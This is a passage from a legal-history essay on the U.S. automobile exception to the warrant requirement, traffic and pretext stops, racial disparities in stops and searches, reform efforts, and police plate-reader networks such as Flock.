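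The majority's reasoning makes sense for some drivers, such as an innocent family on a country road at night, who might prefer a ten-minute search to waiting several hours while an officer finds a judge. It makes no sense for four men under arrest, who had no use for the car. Justice John Marshall Harlan, the only dissenter on this point, thought that the urgency ended once police had control of the vehicle. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Chambers v. Maroney* says that Justice Byron White, who wrote the majority opinion, "simply fudged the facts". That is a little harsh, because White did have a reason, but his reason supported letting drivers choose between waiting and an immediate search, and the Court gave that choice to the police.

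In Pennsylvania v. Labron (1996), the justices stopped requiring separate proof of urgency. If a car works and police have probable cause, they may search it without a warrant, even if they had plenty of time to get one.

### Bags in the boot

In *Carroll* and *Chambers*, officers searched parts of the car itself, a seat and a compartment under the dashboard. A bag is separate from the car, and police can easily carry it to a judge. The justices at first thought this mattered. In *Chadwick*, federal agents arrested a man just after he put a 200-pound padlocked footlocker in the boot of his car, and later opened the footlocker without a warrant. In Arkansas v. Sanders (1979), police followed a green suitcase from an airport, stopped the taxi carrying it and opened the suitcase at the roadside. Both contained marijuana, as the police expected, and both times the Court ruled that the police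 should have got a warrant first.

In November 1978 an informant told a Washington detective that a man called "Bandit" was selling drugs from the boot of a maroon Chevrolet on Ridge Street. Police found the car parked and checked its number plate. Within minutes, a computer check on its owner, Albert Ross, showed that he used the name Bandit and fitted the description. They stopped Ross, found a bullet on the front seat and a pistol in the glove compartment, and arrested him. In the boot they opened a brown paper bag and found heroin. At the police station they unzipped a leather pouch and found $3,200.

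An appeals court ruled that police needed a warrant to search both containers, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision six to three in United States v. Ross (1982). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that when police have probable cause to search a whole car, they may search it as thoroughly as a judge could have authorised, including any container that might hold what they are looking for. So if they believe a van is carrying people across the border illegally, they may not open a suitcase to look for them.

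Stevens had some good arguments. Smugglers almost always put contraband in containers, so a rule that protected every bag would have made *Carroll* nearly useless. If Cronenwett could rip open a car seat, it would be odd to forbid him from looking inside a sack hidden in it. Stevens also refused to give a briefcase more protection than a paper bag, because a traveller with a toothbrush in a "knotted scarf" has the same claim to privacy as an executive.

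Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, correctly argued that neither of the usual reasons for searching cars without a warrant applied to the bag. Police had Ross in handcuffs and could have taken the bag to a judge, so mobility did not justify skipping the warrant. And people do not expect less privacy in a bag because it is in a car. The majority was really relying on convenience, since holding every bag for a judge would have taken police time, and Marshall did not think that saving time was enough to remove a constitutional protection. He also saw nothing to celebrate in treating rich and poor alike under a rule by which "all citizens lose vital Fourth Amendment protection."

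*Ross* also left a strange distinction. If an informant said there was heroin somewhere in the car, police could open a bag they found there without a warrant, but if he said the heroin was in a brown bag in the boot, *Sanders* still required one. An appeals judge had complained that officers would have to know "enough, but not too much".

The Court removed the distinction in *Acevedo*. The Pepperdine School of Public Policy's *Constitutional Law Cases* gives part of the opinion's timeline. Police in Santa Ana, California, were watching an apartment where a man had taken a package of marijuana. At about 11:45 an officer left to get a search warrant. Around 12:05 a second man came out with a blue knapsack, and officers stopped him as he drove off and found a pound and a half of marijuana in the knapsack. Then Charles Acevedo arrived, stayed for about ten minutes, came out with a full-looking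 paper bag, put it in the boot of his car and started to drive away. Officers stopped him and opened the bag.

Here the original reason applied to the stop, because one officer was already on his way to a judge and the marijuana was being driven away. It did not apply to opening the bag, which the police could have kept until he returned with a warrant. The Court nevertheless ruled, six to three, that police with probable cause only for a container in a car could open it without a warrant, but could not search the rest of the car.

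Stevens dissented, although he had written *Ross*. He argued that under the new rule a briefcase lost its privacy when its owner got into a taxi with it. The man with the heroin now loses the protection of a warrant when he puts the bag in his boot, and officers who want to avoid applying for a warrant can wait until he reaches his car.

### Regulation as a reason for less privacy

*Chambers* had weakened the mobility argument so much that the justices needed another reason to allow searches of cars without a warrant. They developed one in the 1970s, in cases about impounded cars. Police usually list the contents of a car they tow, and *South Dakota v. Opperman* (1976) allowed them to do this without a warrant or any suspicion of a crime. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that people expect less privacy in a car than in a home or office, partly because "automobiles, unlike homes, are subjected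 to pervasive and continuing governmental regulation". His examples were licensing, periodic inspections, and the daily stops police make for expired plates, excessive noise and broken headlights.

Burger applied the same reasoning to a drug search in the U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Carney* (1985). On 31 May 1979, federal drug agents spent an hour and a quarter watching a small Dodge motor home with its shades down in a downtown San Diego car park. When a visitor came out, the agents stopped him, and he told them Charles Carney had given him marijuana. At their request he went back and knocked, and Carney stepped outside. An agent went in without a warrant and saw marijuana, plastic bags and a scale on a table. Officers later searched the motor home at the police station and found more marijuana in the cupboards and refrigerator.

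California's highest court had ruled for Carney, reasoning that the exception now rested mainly on people's lower expectation of privacy in a car, and that people who live in a motor home expect about as much privacy there as in a house. That was a fair reading of the recent cases, and it would have limited the exception. Burger answered that the lower expectation comes from "the pervasive regulation of vehicles capable of traveling on the public highways", not from what an officer can see through the windows. A motor home has a number plate and must pass inspections like any other vehicle, so its curtains and refrigerator made no difference.

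Burger argued that because the state requires plates, licences and working lights, police routinely stop and examine cars. Drivers know this, he reasoned, so they expect less privacy in their cars, and police with probable cause may therefore search a car without a warrant. The early steps are plausible, but the last is a large jump. Vehicle inspectors check lamps, brakes and exhausts, which gives them no reason to look in a refrigerator. Burger wrote that the public was "fully aware" of having less privacy in its cars, but he cited no evidence of what drivers believed.

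Cities regulate houses too, and send inspectors to check their wiring and plumbing. But in Camara v. Municipal Court (1967), the Supreme Court held that a householder could refuse to let a housing inspector in without a warrant. Regulation alone therefore cannot explain why cars get less protection. The justices must also have thought that privacy matters more at home. That is reasonable, but it made the motor home a difficult case, even though it had a number plate like any car.

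Burger's practical argument was stronger. If Carney had won, courts would have had to decide how large and well furnished a vehicle must be to count as a home, and drug dealers would have had a good reason to buy motor homes. The original reason for the exception also partly applied, since Carney could have driven off "by the turn of an ignition key", though he was already outside with the agents. Stevens, dissenting again, noted that the car park was only a few blocks from a courthouse with dozens of magistrates.

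Traffic regulation thus weakened a protection that had nothing to do with traffic. The committee that wrote the Uniform Vehicle Code in 1926 recommended plates, brakes and lamps to reduce road deaths. Almost sixty years later, the Supreme Court cited rules of that kind as a reason police could search a motor home's refrigerator without a judge's approval. A driver with valid plates and working headlights had the same reduced privacy as one with neither, because the argument depended on the existence of the regulations, not on whether anyone had broken them.

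Carney's case did not settle whether the exception covers a motor home that somebody is plainly living in. Burger listed factors a court might consider: the vehicle's location and whether it is on blocks, connected to utilities, within easy reach of a road, and licensed. Under the last factor, registering a vehicle with the state counts against its owner's privacy.

### Two limits

The Court has refused to extend the exception in two important directions. In *Almeida-Sanchez v. United States* (1973), Border Patrol officers had stopped a man with a valid work permit on a California road at least 20 miles north of the Mexican border, searched his car and found marijuana. They had no warrant and, as the government admitted, no probable cause. A federal law let them search vehicles within a reasonable distance of the border, which a regulation set at 100 miles. The Court held 5–4 that the search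 was unconstitutional, because even a car search under *Carroll* requires probable cause.

The government had compared the search to warrantless inspections of gun dealers and liquor sellers, which are allowed because those trades are closely regulated. Justice Potter Stewart replied that a dealer who enters such a trade in effect accepts its inspections, and that a man driving along a road had not accepted a search. Three years later, Burger cited the regulation of cars as a reason to expect less privacy in them. Stewart's opinion does not strictly conflict with Burger's in *Carney*, since Stewart was deciding whether police needed probable cause and Burger was deciding whether they also needed a warrant. But Stewart's point about consent would have been a good objection to *Carney*. Most Americans need a car to get to work, and it is hard to see how driving one amounts to accepting a search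 of the boot.

The other limit concerns where the vehicle is. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Collins v. Virginia* (2018), Officer David Rhodes was looking for an orange and black motorcycle that had been in two traffic incidents and was probably stolen. On Ryan Collins's Facebook page, he found photographs of it parked in the driveway of a house. From the street, he saw a similar shape under a white tarp. He walked up the driveway without a warrant, lifted the tarp, checked the plate and vehicle identification number, and confirmed that the motorcycle was stolen. He then waited in his car for Collins to come home. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Drives Home Its Concern for Privacy in Collins v. Virginia*, Collins admitted that he had bought the motorcycle without a title.

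Eight of the nine justices ruled against the search. The area immediately around a home, its curtilage, counts as part of the home under the Fourth Amendment, and the top of this drive was a partly enclosed space next to the house. Howe (2018) reported on the day of the ruling that the exception rests on cars' mobility and their regulation by the state, neither of which takes account of a resident's privacy at home. Virginia had proposed protecting garages but not open drives. The majority objected that this would favour people who could afford garages. Justice Samuel Alito, the only dissenter, argued that the motorcycle could leave as easily from the drive as from the kerb, where Rhodes would have needed no warrant. He was right about that, so mobility alone cannot explain the ruling, in which the majority gave more weight to the home.

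The table below shows how the law would now treat the man with the heroin. In every row, the police have the same probable cause and he has not consented to a search.

| Where the bag is | Do police need a warrant to get at it and open it? |
|---|---|
| In his house | Yes, except in an emergency |
| In his hand in the street | Not to take it, but normally yes to open it, unless they arrest him and search what he is carrying |
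| In the boot of his car on the road | No |
| In his motor home in a public car park | No |
| In his motor home on blocks, connected to the mains | The Supreme Court left this open in 1985 |
| In his car, parked right beside his house | Yes |

The protection in the last row lasts only until the vehicle is driven away. Rhodes searched the motorcycle and then waited in his car. If he had instead waited until Collins rode it into the street, he could have stopped Collins there and, with probable cause, examined the motorcycle without a warrant.

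## The routine traffic stop, from highway patrol to drug searches, 1930–2026

The car exception is of little use on the road until an officer has a reason to stop a car. Most stops begin with a traffic offence such as speeding or a broken tail light. The officer can then look through the windows, notice a smell, check the driver's record and ask questions, and any of these may give him probable cause for a search.

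Traffic stops became routine as highway patrols spread in the 1930s, but courts gave little guidance on them. Police regularly stopped drivers just to check their licences, although Taft had insisted on probable cause in *Carroll*.

### Charles Reich's complaint

In 1966 Charles Reich, the Yale professor who had criticised the idea of driving as a privilege, wrote in the Yale Law Journal about the many times police had stopped him. Seo retells the article in *The New Public*. The stops were in several states, from New York to Oregon, and always in daylight. Officers asked for his licence and asked where he was coming from, where he was going and what his business was. When he asked why they had stopped him, they said they were "just checking". Near Boston a policeman looked at his licence and asked, "What were you doing in Boston, Charlie?"

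Reich found no court decisions on whether police could stop an innocent person, what they could ask, or whether the person could refuse to answer. Refusing was risky in any case, because an officer could always accuse an awkward driver of faulty equipment, an obstructed window or careless driving. The charge might fail in court, but by then the driver would have gone through an arrest, perhaps a night in jail, and the expense of a trial.

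Officers may have singled Reich out because he was gay, which he kept secret at the time. Seo doubts it, because other respectable people were sending similar complaints to the American Civil Liberties Union. In 1964 Eugene Weiner, the vice president of a Philadelphia company, asked an officer why he had stopped him. The officer searched the boot before explaining that he was looking for stolen Chevrolets. Weiner asked how long this would take, and the officer told him to get back in the car and shut up. When Weiner wrote down the officer's name and badge number, the officer took him to the police station.

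Reich knew that police were much more likely to stop a Black man than a white one, but he gave the point little space. He wanted to show that the problem affected everybody, and teenagers were the minority he thought deserved special mention.

A year earlier, in Griswold v. Connecticut, the Supreme Court had struck down a ban on contraceptives because it invaded the privacy of married couples. Reich at first wanted a similar right of "privacy in public" that would protect people in their cars, but by the end of the article he had settled for a list of rules. Police should stop a person only if something particular about him gave cause to believe he had committed a crime. They should identify themselves, explain the stop and be civil, and the person need not answer their questions. Seo points out that Reich did not say which crimes he meant. Many traffic offences were crimes, so his first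 rule would have let police stop almost any driver.

The Supreme Court made a similar retreat in Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville (1972). Police in Florida had arrested two white women and their Black dates, who were driving to a nightclub, for "prowling by auto" under a vagrancy law. Justice William Douglas quoted Reich in his opinion, and his early drafts had relied on a fundamental right to move about freely. Other justices were sceptical of such a right, so the Court struck the law down for vagueness instead. Florida then passed a narrower loitering law that still let officers make such arrests if they could point to circumstances that would cause reasonable alarm.

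Seo argues that courts followed this pattern for the rest of the century. They gave drivers procedural rights, which govern how an officer carries out a stop, but no right to be left alone in a car. Officers who learned the procedure kept nearly all their freedom to choose whom to stop. She thinks the Cold War made this approach attractive because Americans wanted strong policing that they could distinguish from policing in the Soviet Union. That explanation is hard to test, but her description of the result fits most later traffic cases.

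### From the flashing lights to the driver's release

To stop a driver, an officer needs at least reasonable suspicion, a standard that comes from Terry v. Ohio (1968), a case about pedestrians. A Cleveland detective watched two men walk back and forth past a shop and peer into its window about two dozen times, and suspected that they were planning a robbery. He stopped them, patted down their clothes and found guns. The Court allowed this although he lacked probable cause. An officer who can point to specific facts suggesting a crime may stop a person briefly, and may feel their outer clothing for weapons if he reasonably believes they are armed and dangerous. Courts soon applied the same standard to drivers.

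Delaware v. Prouse (1979) concerned a patrolman who stopped a car to check the driver's licence and registration, though he had noticed nothing wrong. He smelled marijuana as he walked up and saw some on the car floor. The Court ruled eight to one that, to make the stop, he needed at least reasonable suspicion that the driver was unlicensed, the car was unregistered or someone in it had broken some other law. The ruling left states free to set up roadblocks that question every driver, since officers there do not choose whom to stop.

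*Prouse* took a power away from the police entirely, so it is a partial exception to Seo's argument. Reich would have welcomed it. But an officer could get around it by following a car until the driver broke a traffic rule, which would not take long if Vollmer was right about how often people did so.

Two later decisions made it easier for police to find a reason to stop a car. In Navarette v. California (2014), the Court let police stop a truck because an anonymous caller had reported that it had run her off the road. In Heien v. North Carolina (2014), a sergeant stopped a car because one of its brake lights was out. A state appeals court later decided that North Carolina required only one working brake light, so the car was legal. The Supreme Court upheld the stop, eight to one, because the sergeant's misreading of the law was reasonable. Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the objection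 that this was unfair to drivers, who are still fined when they misread the traffic code. He wrote that the sergeant's mistake could justify a stop but not a conviction for a brake-light offence. He was right about that, but the police had found cocaine in the car, and the state could still use it as evidence.

In Kansas v. Glover (2020), a deputy checked the number plate of a pickup truck and learned that the owner's licence had been revoked. He stopped the truck without looking to see who was driving. The Court held eight to one that the deputy could assume the owner was driving unless he knew something that suggested otherwise, such as that the driver looked decades younger. A deputy can now look up a plate while following a car, and the result may justify a stop even if he has seen no traffic violation.

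Once the car has stopped, the officer may order the driver out. Two Philadelphia policemen stopped Harry Mimms for an expired plate and ordered him out, and one of them noticed a bulge under his jacket that turned out to be a revolver. The officer had no earlier reason to think Mimms dangerous, but he routinely ordered every driver out. In Pennsylvania v. Mimms (1977), the Court approved the practice, reasoning that approaching a seated driver is dangerous for officers and that getting out is a small added burden for a driver who has already been stopped. Twenty years later it extended the rule to passengers. The safety argument is serious, but the order also gives an officer a better view of the driver's clothes and the inside of the car, and he does not have to explain it.

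The officer must then choose between a warning, a ticket and an arrest. Gail Atwater was driving slowly through Lago Vista, Texas, with her two small children, and none of them was wearing a seat belt. The maximum fine was $50. An officer handcuffed her, took her to the police station and put her in a cell for about an hour. In Atwater v. City of Lago Vista (2001), the Court ruled five to four that police may arrest a person for any crime they see, however trivial. Justice David Souter conceded that Atwater had suffered a pointless humiliation, but he did not want officers to have to decide at the roadside which offences were serious enough for jail. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, thought an officer should have to give a reason for choosing an arrest over a ticket.

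An officer's choice between a ticket and an arrest matters because police may fully search anyone they lawfully arrest, without any reason to expect a weapon or evidence. The Supreme Court established this rule in *United States v. Robinson* (1973), in which a Washington policeman had arrested a man for driving after his licence had been revoked, searched his pockets and found 14 capsules of heroin in a crumpled cigarette packet. The Court ruled unanimously in *Knowles v. Iowa* (1998) that a ticket gives police no such power. An officer who wants to search a driver's pockets therefore has a reason to make an arrest he would otherwise not bother with. After *Atwater*, a missing seat belt can be enough to justify that arrest, although some states have stricter rules.

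The Supreme Court limited how long a traffic stop may last in Rodriguez v. United States (2015). A Nebraska officer with a police dog had stopped Dennys Rodriguez for driving on the shoulder of a highway. The officer checked his papers, gave him a written warning and asked to walk the dog round the car. Rodriguez refused, and the officer made him wait seven or eight minutes until a colleague arrived. The dog then smelled methamphetamine. The Court had already allowed dog sniffs during ordinary stops, but it ruled six to three that police may not prolong a stop for one unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime. Otherwise, their authority ends when they have finished the traffic business, or should have finished it.

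*Rodriguez* is the best limit drivers have won since *Prouse*, but an appeals court let Rodriguez's own conviction stand because the officer had followed the law as courts understood it at the time. Police can still use a dog if it arrives while an officer is writing the ticket.

Officers can also ask a driver for permission to search the car. A driver who agrees gives up the right to object to the search, and under Schneckloth v. Bustamonte (1973) officers don't have to tell drivers that they may refuse. In Ohio v. Robinette (1996), a deputy gave a speeding driver a warning, handed back his licence, then asked whether he had drugs in the car and whether he could search it, and the driver agreed. Ohio's highest court had required officers to tell drivers they were free to go before asking, but the US Supreme Court rejected that requirement. Many drivers in that position probably believe they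 have to agree.

### Drug training and the stop of Michael Whren

In a pretext stop, an officer stops a driver for a minor traffic violation to look for evidence of something else. Individual officers had long made such stops, but in the 1980s the federal government began to teach them as a method. *Operations Pipeline and Convoy*, an account by the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), traces the idea to state troopers in New Mexico and New Jersey, who noticed that more and more of their stops on Interstates 40 and 95 led to drugs. The troopers worked out what the couriers had in common and which questions tended to expose them. In 1984 the DEA built a national programme, Operation Pipeline, on their work. The agency's intelligence centre in El Paso, Texas, ran dozens of schools a year for state and local police and answered officers' requests for record checks during stops.

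The DEA insists that Operation Pipeline does not advocate profiling by race. Its instructors taught officers to look for signs of nervousness or deception, and for hiding places that earlier couriers had used. The method depended on the traffic code, since officers who stopped more cars had more chances to use the training. In a notice for the 2008 courses, the DEA described the goal as teaching uniformed officers to spot signs of crime "while they are engaged in traffic enforcement operations".

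The U.S. Supreme Court ruled on pretext stops in *Whren v. United States* (1996), twelve years after Pipeline began. On the evening of 10 June 1993, plainclothes vice officers in Washington were driving an unmarked car through what the Court called a "high drug area". They passed a dark Nissan Pathfinder that had temporary plates and young occupants and was waiting at a stop sign. The driver was looking into his passenger's lap, and the truck stayed there for more than 20 seconds. When the officers made a U-turn towards it, the driver turned right without signalling and drove off at what they considered an unreasonable speed.

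The officers caught up with the car at a red light. Officer Ephraim Soto walked to the driver's window and saw two large plastic bags of what looked like crack cocaine in the hands of the passenger, Michael Whren. Police arrested Whren and the driver, James Brown, and a court convicted them of federal drug crimes. Soto testified that he had gone over to warn Brown about his driving. His explanation was hard to believe, since the city's police regulations let plainclothes officers in unmarked cars enforce traffic law only when a violation immediately threatened someone's safety.

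Whren and Brown, who were both Black, admitted that Brown had broken the traffic code. They argued that this should not be enough to justify the stop, because the code was so detailed that hardly any driver could comply with all of it. Police could therefore stop almost anyone, and might choose whom to stop by race. The two men proposed that judges ask whether a reasonable officer would have made the stop for the reason given.

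All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court had never let an officer's motive invalidate a stop or search that rested on probable cause. He cited *Robinson*, where it had not mattered whether the policeman feared for his safety when he searched the cigarette packet. The Court had objected to pretexts only in cases involving inventories and inspections, which police may carry out without probable cause. He reasoned that because those searches need no evidence against anyone, their purpose justifies them.

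Scalia agreed that the Constitution forbids officers to pick drivers by race. He held that a driver stopped for that reason should rely on the Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from discriminating, and not on the Fourth Amendment. He also thought the proposed test was unworkable because judges would have to guess what an imaginary officer would have done, and the answer would change from town to town. Under the test, Soto's stop would have been illegal because he was in plain clothes, but legal if he had been wearing a uniform.

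Some of this is persuasive, since officers often have mixed motives and a rule against pretext would reward those who lie well about their motives. But the argument about local variation is weak, because the legality of traffic stops already varies from place to place. Window tint that is legal in one state gives police a reason to stop a car in another.

The main objection to *Whren* is that probable cause can't keep officers from choosing drivers at will, as the justices had trusted it to do in *Prouse*, unless many drivers obey the law. Scalia replied that the Court knew of "no principle" for deciding when a code had become so broad, and violations so common, that breaking it no longer justified enforcement. That is a fair reason for not striking out parts of the traffic code, but Whren and Brown had asked only for a check on how police used it, and in their case the police department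 had already put the standard in writing.

Scalia's remedy for racial selection is also difficult to use. A month before *Whren*, in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court had ruled that defendants who allege a racially selective prosecution must show that the government could have prosecuted similar people of other races and did not. A driver can rarely prove the same about a patrol officer, because police keep no record of the speeding cars they ignored. In the UCLA Law Review, Carbado and Feingold (2022) rewrote the *Whren* opinion as they think Thurgood Marshall, who had retired in 1991, should have written it. In their version, the Fourth Amendment forbids officers to use a traffic violation as cover for a racially selective stop or as a pretext for investigating another crime without probable cause.

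*Whren* removed the legal risk from a strategy that police were already using, and training in it continued. The DEA's *Operation Pipeline Training Course (3-Day)* (2019) offered patrol officers 24 hours of teaching in Virginia on subjects such as hidden compartments. Blue to Gold's *Drugs on Wheels* (2025), a handout from a private training company, covers the "whisper" stop, in which investigators who already suspect a driver have local police stop him on separate grounds so that he does not learn about the larger investigation. *Whren* makes this easy because an ordinary traffic violation is sufficient grounds for the stop.

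### Who gets stopped and searched

No agency counts every traffic stop in the United States. The Stanford Open Policing Project's *Findings*, which draw on more than 200 million records from police forces across the country, put the total at more than 20 million a year. *Contacts Between Police and the Public, 2022* (Tapp and Davis, 2024), which reports the newest federal survey, estimates that police stopped 12.4 million drivers in 2022, or 5.2 per cent of all drivers. The survey counts each person once, however many times police stopped them, and it covers a later period. Stops seem to have become rarer, since the same survey found 18.7 million stopped drivers in 2018.

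Tapp and Davis also asked what happened to drivers whose latest contact with the police was a traffic stop. If a stop had several outcomes, Tapp and Davis counted only the most serious.

| Drivers stopped in 2022 | No action | Warning | Ticket | Search or arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9.0% | 49.0% | 38.9% | 3.1% |
| Black | 10.6% | 34.7% | 46.1% | 8.6% |
| Hispanic | 7.4% | 35.9% | 52.7% | 4.0% |
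| All | 8.9% | 44.3% | 42.7% | 4.0% |

Police searched or arrested Black drivers nearly three times as often as white drivers, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the survey reaches few people who were searched. In 2020 the figures were 5.6 per cent for Black drivers and 3.9 per cent for white drivers, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap in warnings is steadier, at more than ten percentage points in both years. Officers also have the most discretion over warnings, since a warned driver has usually committed the same kind of offence as a ticketed one.

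It is less clear whether police stop Black drivers more often. In the survey, about 4.0 per cent of white residents and 3.8 per cent of Black residents had most recently dealt with police as the driver in a traffic stop. These figures cover all residents aged 16 or over, including non-drivers, and miss repeated stops of the same person. Using police records, however, the Stanford researchers found that police were about 20 per cent more likely to stop Black drivers than white ones between 2011 and 2017, HuffPost reported.

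Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, examined over 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. Police stopped Black drivers more often than white drivers, and Hispanic drivers less often, relative to each group's share of the driving-age population. These differences alone do not prove discrimination because, as the researchers cautioned, they may partly reflect how people drive.

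The "veil of darkness" test, which Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway introduced in 2006, checks for racial bias in traffic stops by comparing stops in daylight with stops after dark. Officers find it harder to see a driver's race at night, so if they are choosing drivers by race, Black drivers should make up a smaller share of stops after dark. Different people drive at noon and at midnight, so researchers compare stops at the same time of day. At 7 p.m., for example, it is light in summer and dark in winter, but much the same people are driving home from work.

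The Stanford group tightened the comparison further by using stops from the days around the clock changes, when darkness falls an hour earlier or later from one day to the next. According to Stanford News (2020), they found 113,000 suitable stops, and the darker it was, the less likely a stopped driver was to be Black.

The test assumes that drivers do not suddenly change at twilight, as *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (2026) explains. That is mostly reasonable around a clock change. The test has other weaknesses, several of which would hide bias. Officers can see faces under street lamps, and they can guess a driver's race from the car or the neighbourhood. Broken lights are easier to notice at night, which may bring in more poor drivers with old cars. The test also measures only officers' choices among the cars that pass them, so it would not detect a problem if commanders sent most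 patrols to Black neighbourhoods day and night.

Searches need a different test, because by then the officer has seen the driver. The simplest compares how often searches find something. If searches of Black drivers succeed less often than searches of white drivers, police may be searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. But this comparison can mislead. Suppose officers search anyone who seems at least 10 per cent likely to be carrying drugs, and that every suspicious white driver is 50 per cent likely to be carrying them and every suspicious Black driver 20 per cent likely. Searches would then succeed 50 per cent of the time for white drivers and 20 per cent for Black drivers, although officers applied the same standard to both.

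Equal success rates can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose half of the suspicious Black drivers are 80 per cent likely to be carrying drugs and half are 20 per cent likely, and officers search them all. Among suspicious white drivers, half are 50 per cent likely and half are 20 per cent likely, and officers search only the first half. Searches of both groups find drugs 50 per cent of the time, yet police searched Black drivers who were 20 per cent likely to be carrying drugs and released white drivers who were just as likely.

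Stanford researchers built a threshold test, a statistical model that estimates how the likelihood of carrying contraband varies among drivers in each racial or ethnic group and how high that likelihood must be before officers search. The Stanford Computational Policy Lab applied it to about 93 million stops by 21 state patrols and 29 city police forces and found that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. Nobody recorded what each officer saw, so the model has to infer the evidence from the results, and its estimates are less certain than the counts of stops and searches. But it agrees with the darkness test, which has different weaknesses, and together they make it unlikely that chance or driving habits explain the whole gap.

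Police killed more than 100 people at traffic stops in 2023, about 13 per cent of all the people they killed that year, according to a count cited by the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group that campaigns against mass imprisonment.

### Attempts to shrink the power

States may protect drivers more than the Supreme Court requires, and Virginia did so in 2020 with a law that took effect in March 2021. Officers there may not stop a car solely for certain minor faults, such as tinted windows or an object hanging from the mirror. If they do, prosecutors cannot use any evidence from the stop, even if the driver agreed to a search. Philadelphia followed in 2022 with the Driving Equality Act, an ordinance that covers eight minor violations, including a single broken light and a recently expired registration.

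These laws reduce the share of drivers an officer can lawfully stop, which is *v* in the formula for a driver's chance of being stopped. They also avoid the problem Scalia raised in *Whren*, because legislators rather than judges decide which violations are too minor to justify a stop. But officers can still stop drivers for speeding and failing to signal, the violations in that case.

Nashville offers better evidence of what happens when police stop fewer cars. Police there had defended their many stops as a way to reduce serious crime. The Computational Policy Lab's *Open Policing Project* reports that the Stanford researchers found no effect on crime, either immediately or over the long term. Black drivers were stopped more than white drivers, especially for violations like broken tail lights and expired tags. After the study came out, the department cut traffic stops by roughly 75 per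 cent, with no associated rise in serious crime.

Nashville's experience shows that a large police force can give up most of its traffic stops without obvious harm. It doesn't prove that stops never prevent crime, because it is only one city and other things were changing there at the same time. The department chose to make the cut, so a later police chief could reverse it.

Police in Colorado and Washington also searched fewer drivers of every race after those states legalised recreational marijuana at the end of 2012. The Stanford researchers still found that officers there searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than they required for white drivers. Legalisation removed a common reason for searching a car, but officers could still decide whom to search for other reasons.

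A more radical idea is to take traffic enforcement away from the police. Berkeley's city council voted for this in 2020, planning to have unarmed civilian staff make traffic stops. The plan resembled the separate traffic agency Vollmer had wanted. But California law reserves such stops for police officers, which kept the city from carrying it out.

In *The New Public*, Seo also favours separating traffic enforcement from criminal investigation, and she describes ways to do it without a new agency. In 1949 Justice Robert Jackson proposed letting police stop cars freely to enforce traffic rules but requiring a warrant when they were looking for crime. Under that rule, courts would have to examine an officer's purpose, which the Supreme Court refused to do in *Whren*. Seo thinks it would be cleaner to let officers search a car for their own safety but limit the use of what they find as evidence.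 An officer would then gain little by stopping a car for its tail light in the hope of finding drugs. Serious crimes would be the hard cases, since few people would want a court to ignore a murder weapon found this way.

Canada is debating random traffic stops, which American police lost the power to make in 1979. In R. v. Ladouceur (1990), its Supreme Court ruled five to four that police may stop drivers at random to check their licences, insurance, sobriety and vehicles. Joseph-Christopher Luamba, a young Black man from Montreal, says police stopped him nearly a dozen times in the 18 months after he got his licence in 2019 (Lee, 2026, *Luamba Case and Random Traffic Stops in Canada*). None of the stops resulted in a ticket, according to the Canadian radio station CJME.

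After a six-week trial in 2022, Justice Michel Yergeau of Quebec's Superior Court ruled against the random-stop power because it led to racial profiling. The province's Court of Appeal unanimously upheld the decision in 2024, and Canada's Supreme Court heard the case in January 2026. A federal lawyer argued that police need random stops to catch drunk drivers (Lethbridge Herald, 2026), and four provinces took Quebec's side. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which fought the case alongside Luamba, answered that "these stops are not random" and that public safety does not require them. Drunk driving is the government's best argument, because a drunk driver may show no sign of impairment before crashing. But roadblocks could catch many of those drivers without letting officers choose whom to stop. The Court had not ruled by 29 September 2026.

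A victory for Luamba would give Canadian drivers roughly the protection that Americans got from *Prouse*, but it might not protect them from pretext stops. Lee, a defence lawyer in Vancouver, describes *R v Chartier*, a British Columbia ruling of July 2026. Police who suspected drug activity had detained a man over where he had parked. The judge held that they could not rely on the random-stop power while also investigating a crime. Under existing Canadian law, however, they could have enforced traffic law and investigated the crime at the same time if they had seen a traffic or safety violation. The judge found that the police had violated several of the man's rights, but still let the prosecution use the evidence.

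## From number plates to tracking networks, 2000–2026

The deputy in *Glover* looked up one number plate because he had noticed one pickup truck. A plate reader is a camera system that does this for every passing car and stores each plate with the time and place for later searches. American police had some plate readers in the 2000s, but the networks grew much faster after Flock Safety began selling towns solar-powered cameras on poles and linking them.

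### From a passing car to a police alert

*Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, gives one of the fullest descriptions of such a system. Norfolk's police have 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, in commercial areas and on the main roads in and out of the city. Suppose a woman drives a grey hatchback with a roof rack past one of them on her way to work.

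The camera photographs her car, as it does nearly every car going in that direction, day and night. Software reads the plate. It also notes the car's make, type and colour, along with details such as a roof rack or bumper sticker. Flock calls this description a "Vehicle Fingerprint". The system sends the picture to a server, which stores it with the time and place, whether or not anyone suspects the driver of anything.

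An officer who logs in can search the record by all or part of a plate, or by a description alone, such as "grey hatchback, roof rack", and see when and where matching cars passed a camera. Officers can also call up every car that one camera photographed during a chosen period. If they put a plate on a "hotlist", the system alerts them when a camera next reads it. Hotlists typically cover stolen cars and missing people, but officers can make their own.

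An alert can lead straight to a traffic stop. In January 2024 an officer in Gautier, Mississippi, got one on his phone for a car linked to Elijah Porter, who was wanted for aggravated assault. The officer had no description of Porter, but he stopped the car and found a pistol converted into a machine gun. In March 2026 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Porter* (FindLaw) that the alert alone gave him reasonable suspicion.

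Each police department decides which of its staff can log in, and can give other departments access to its cameras. According to Fortune (2026), thousands of agencies in 49 states can search and share Flock's data. They do so "with a few keystrokes and without a warrant" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Norfolk's police can also search 43 cameras in the city that others own.

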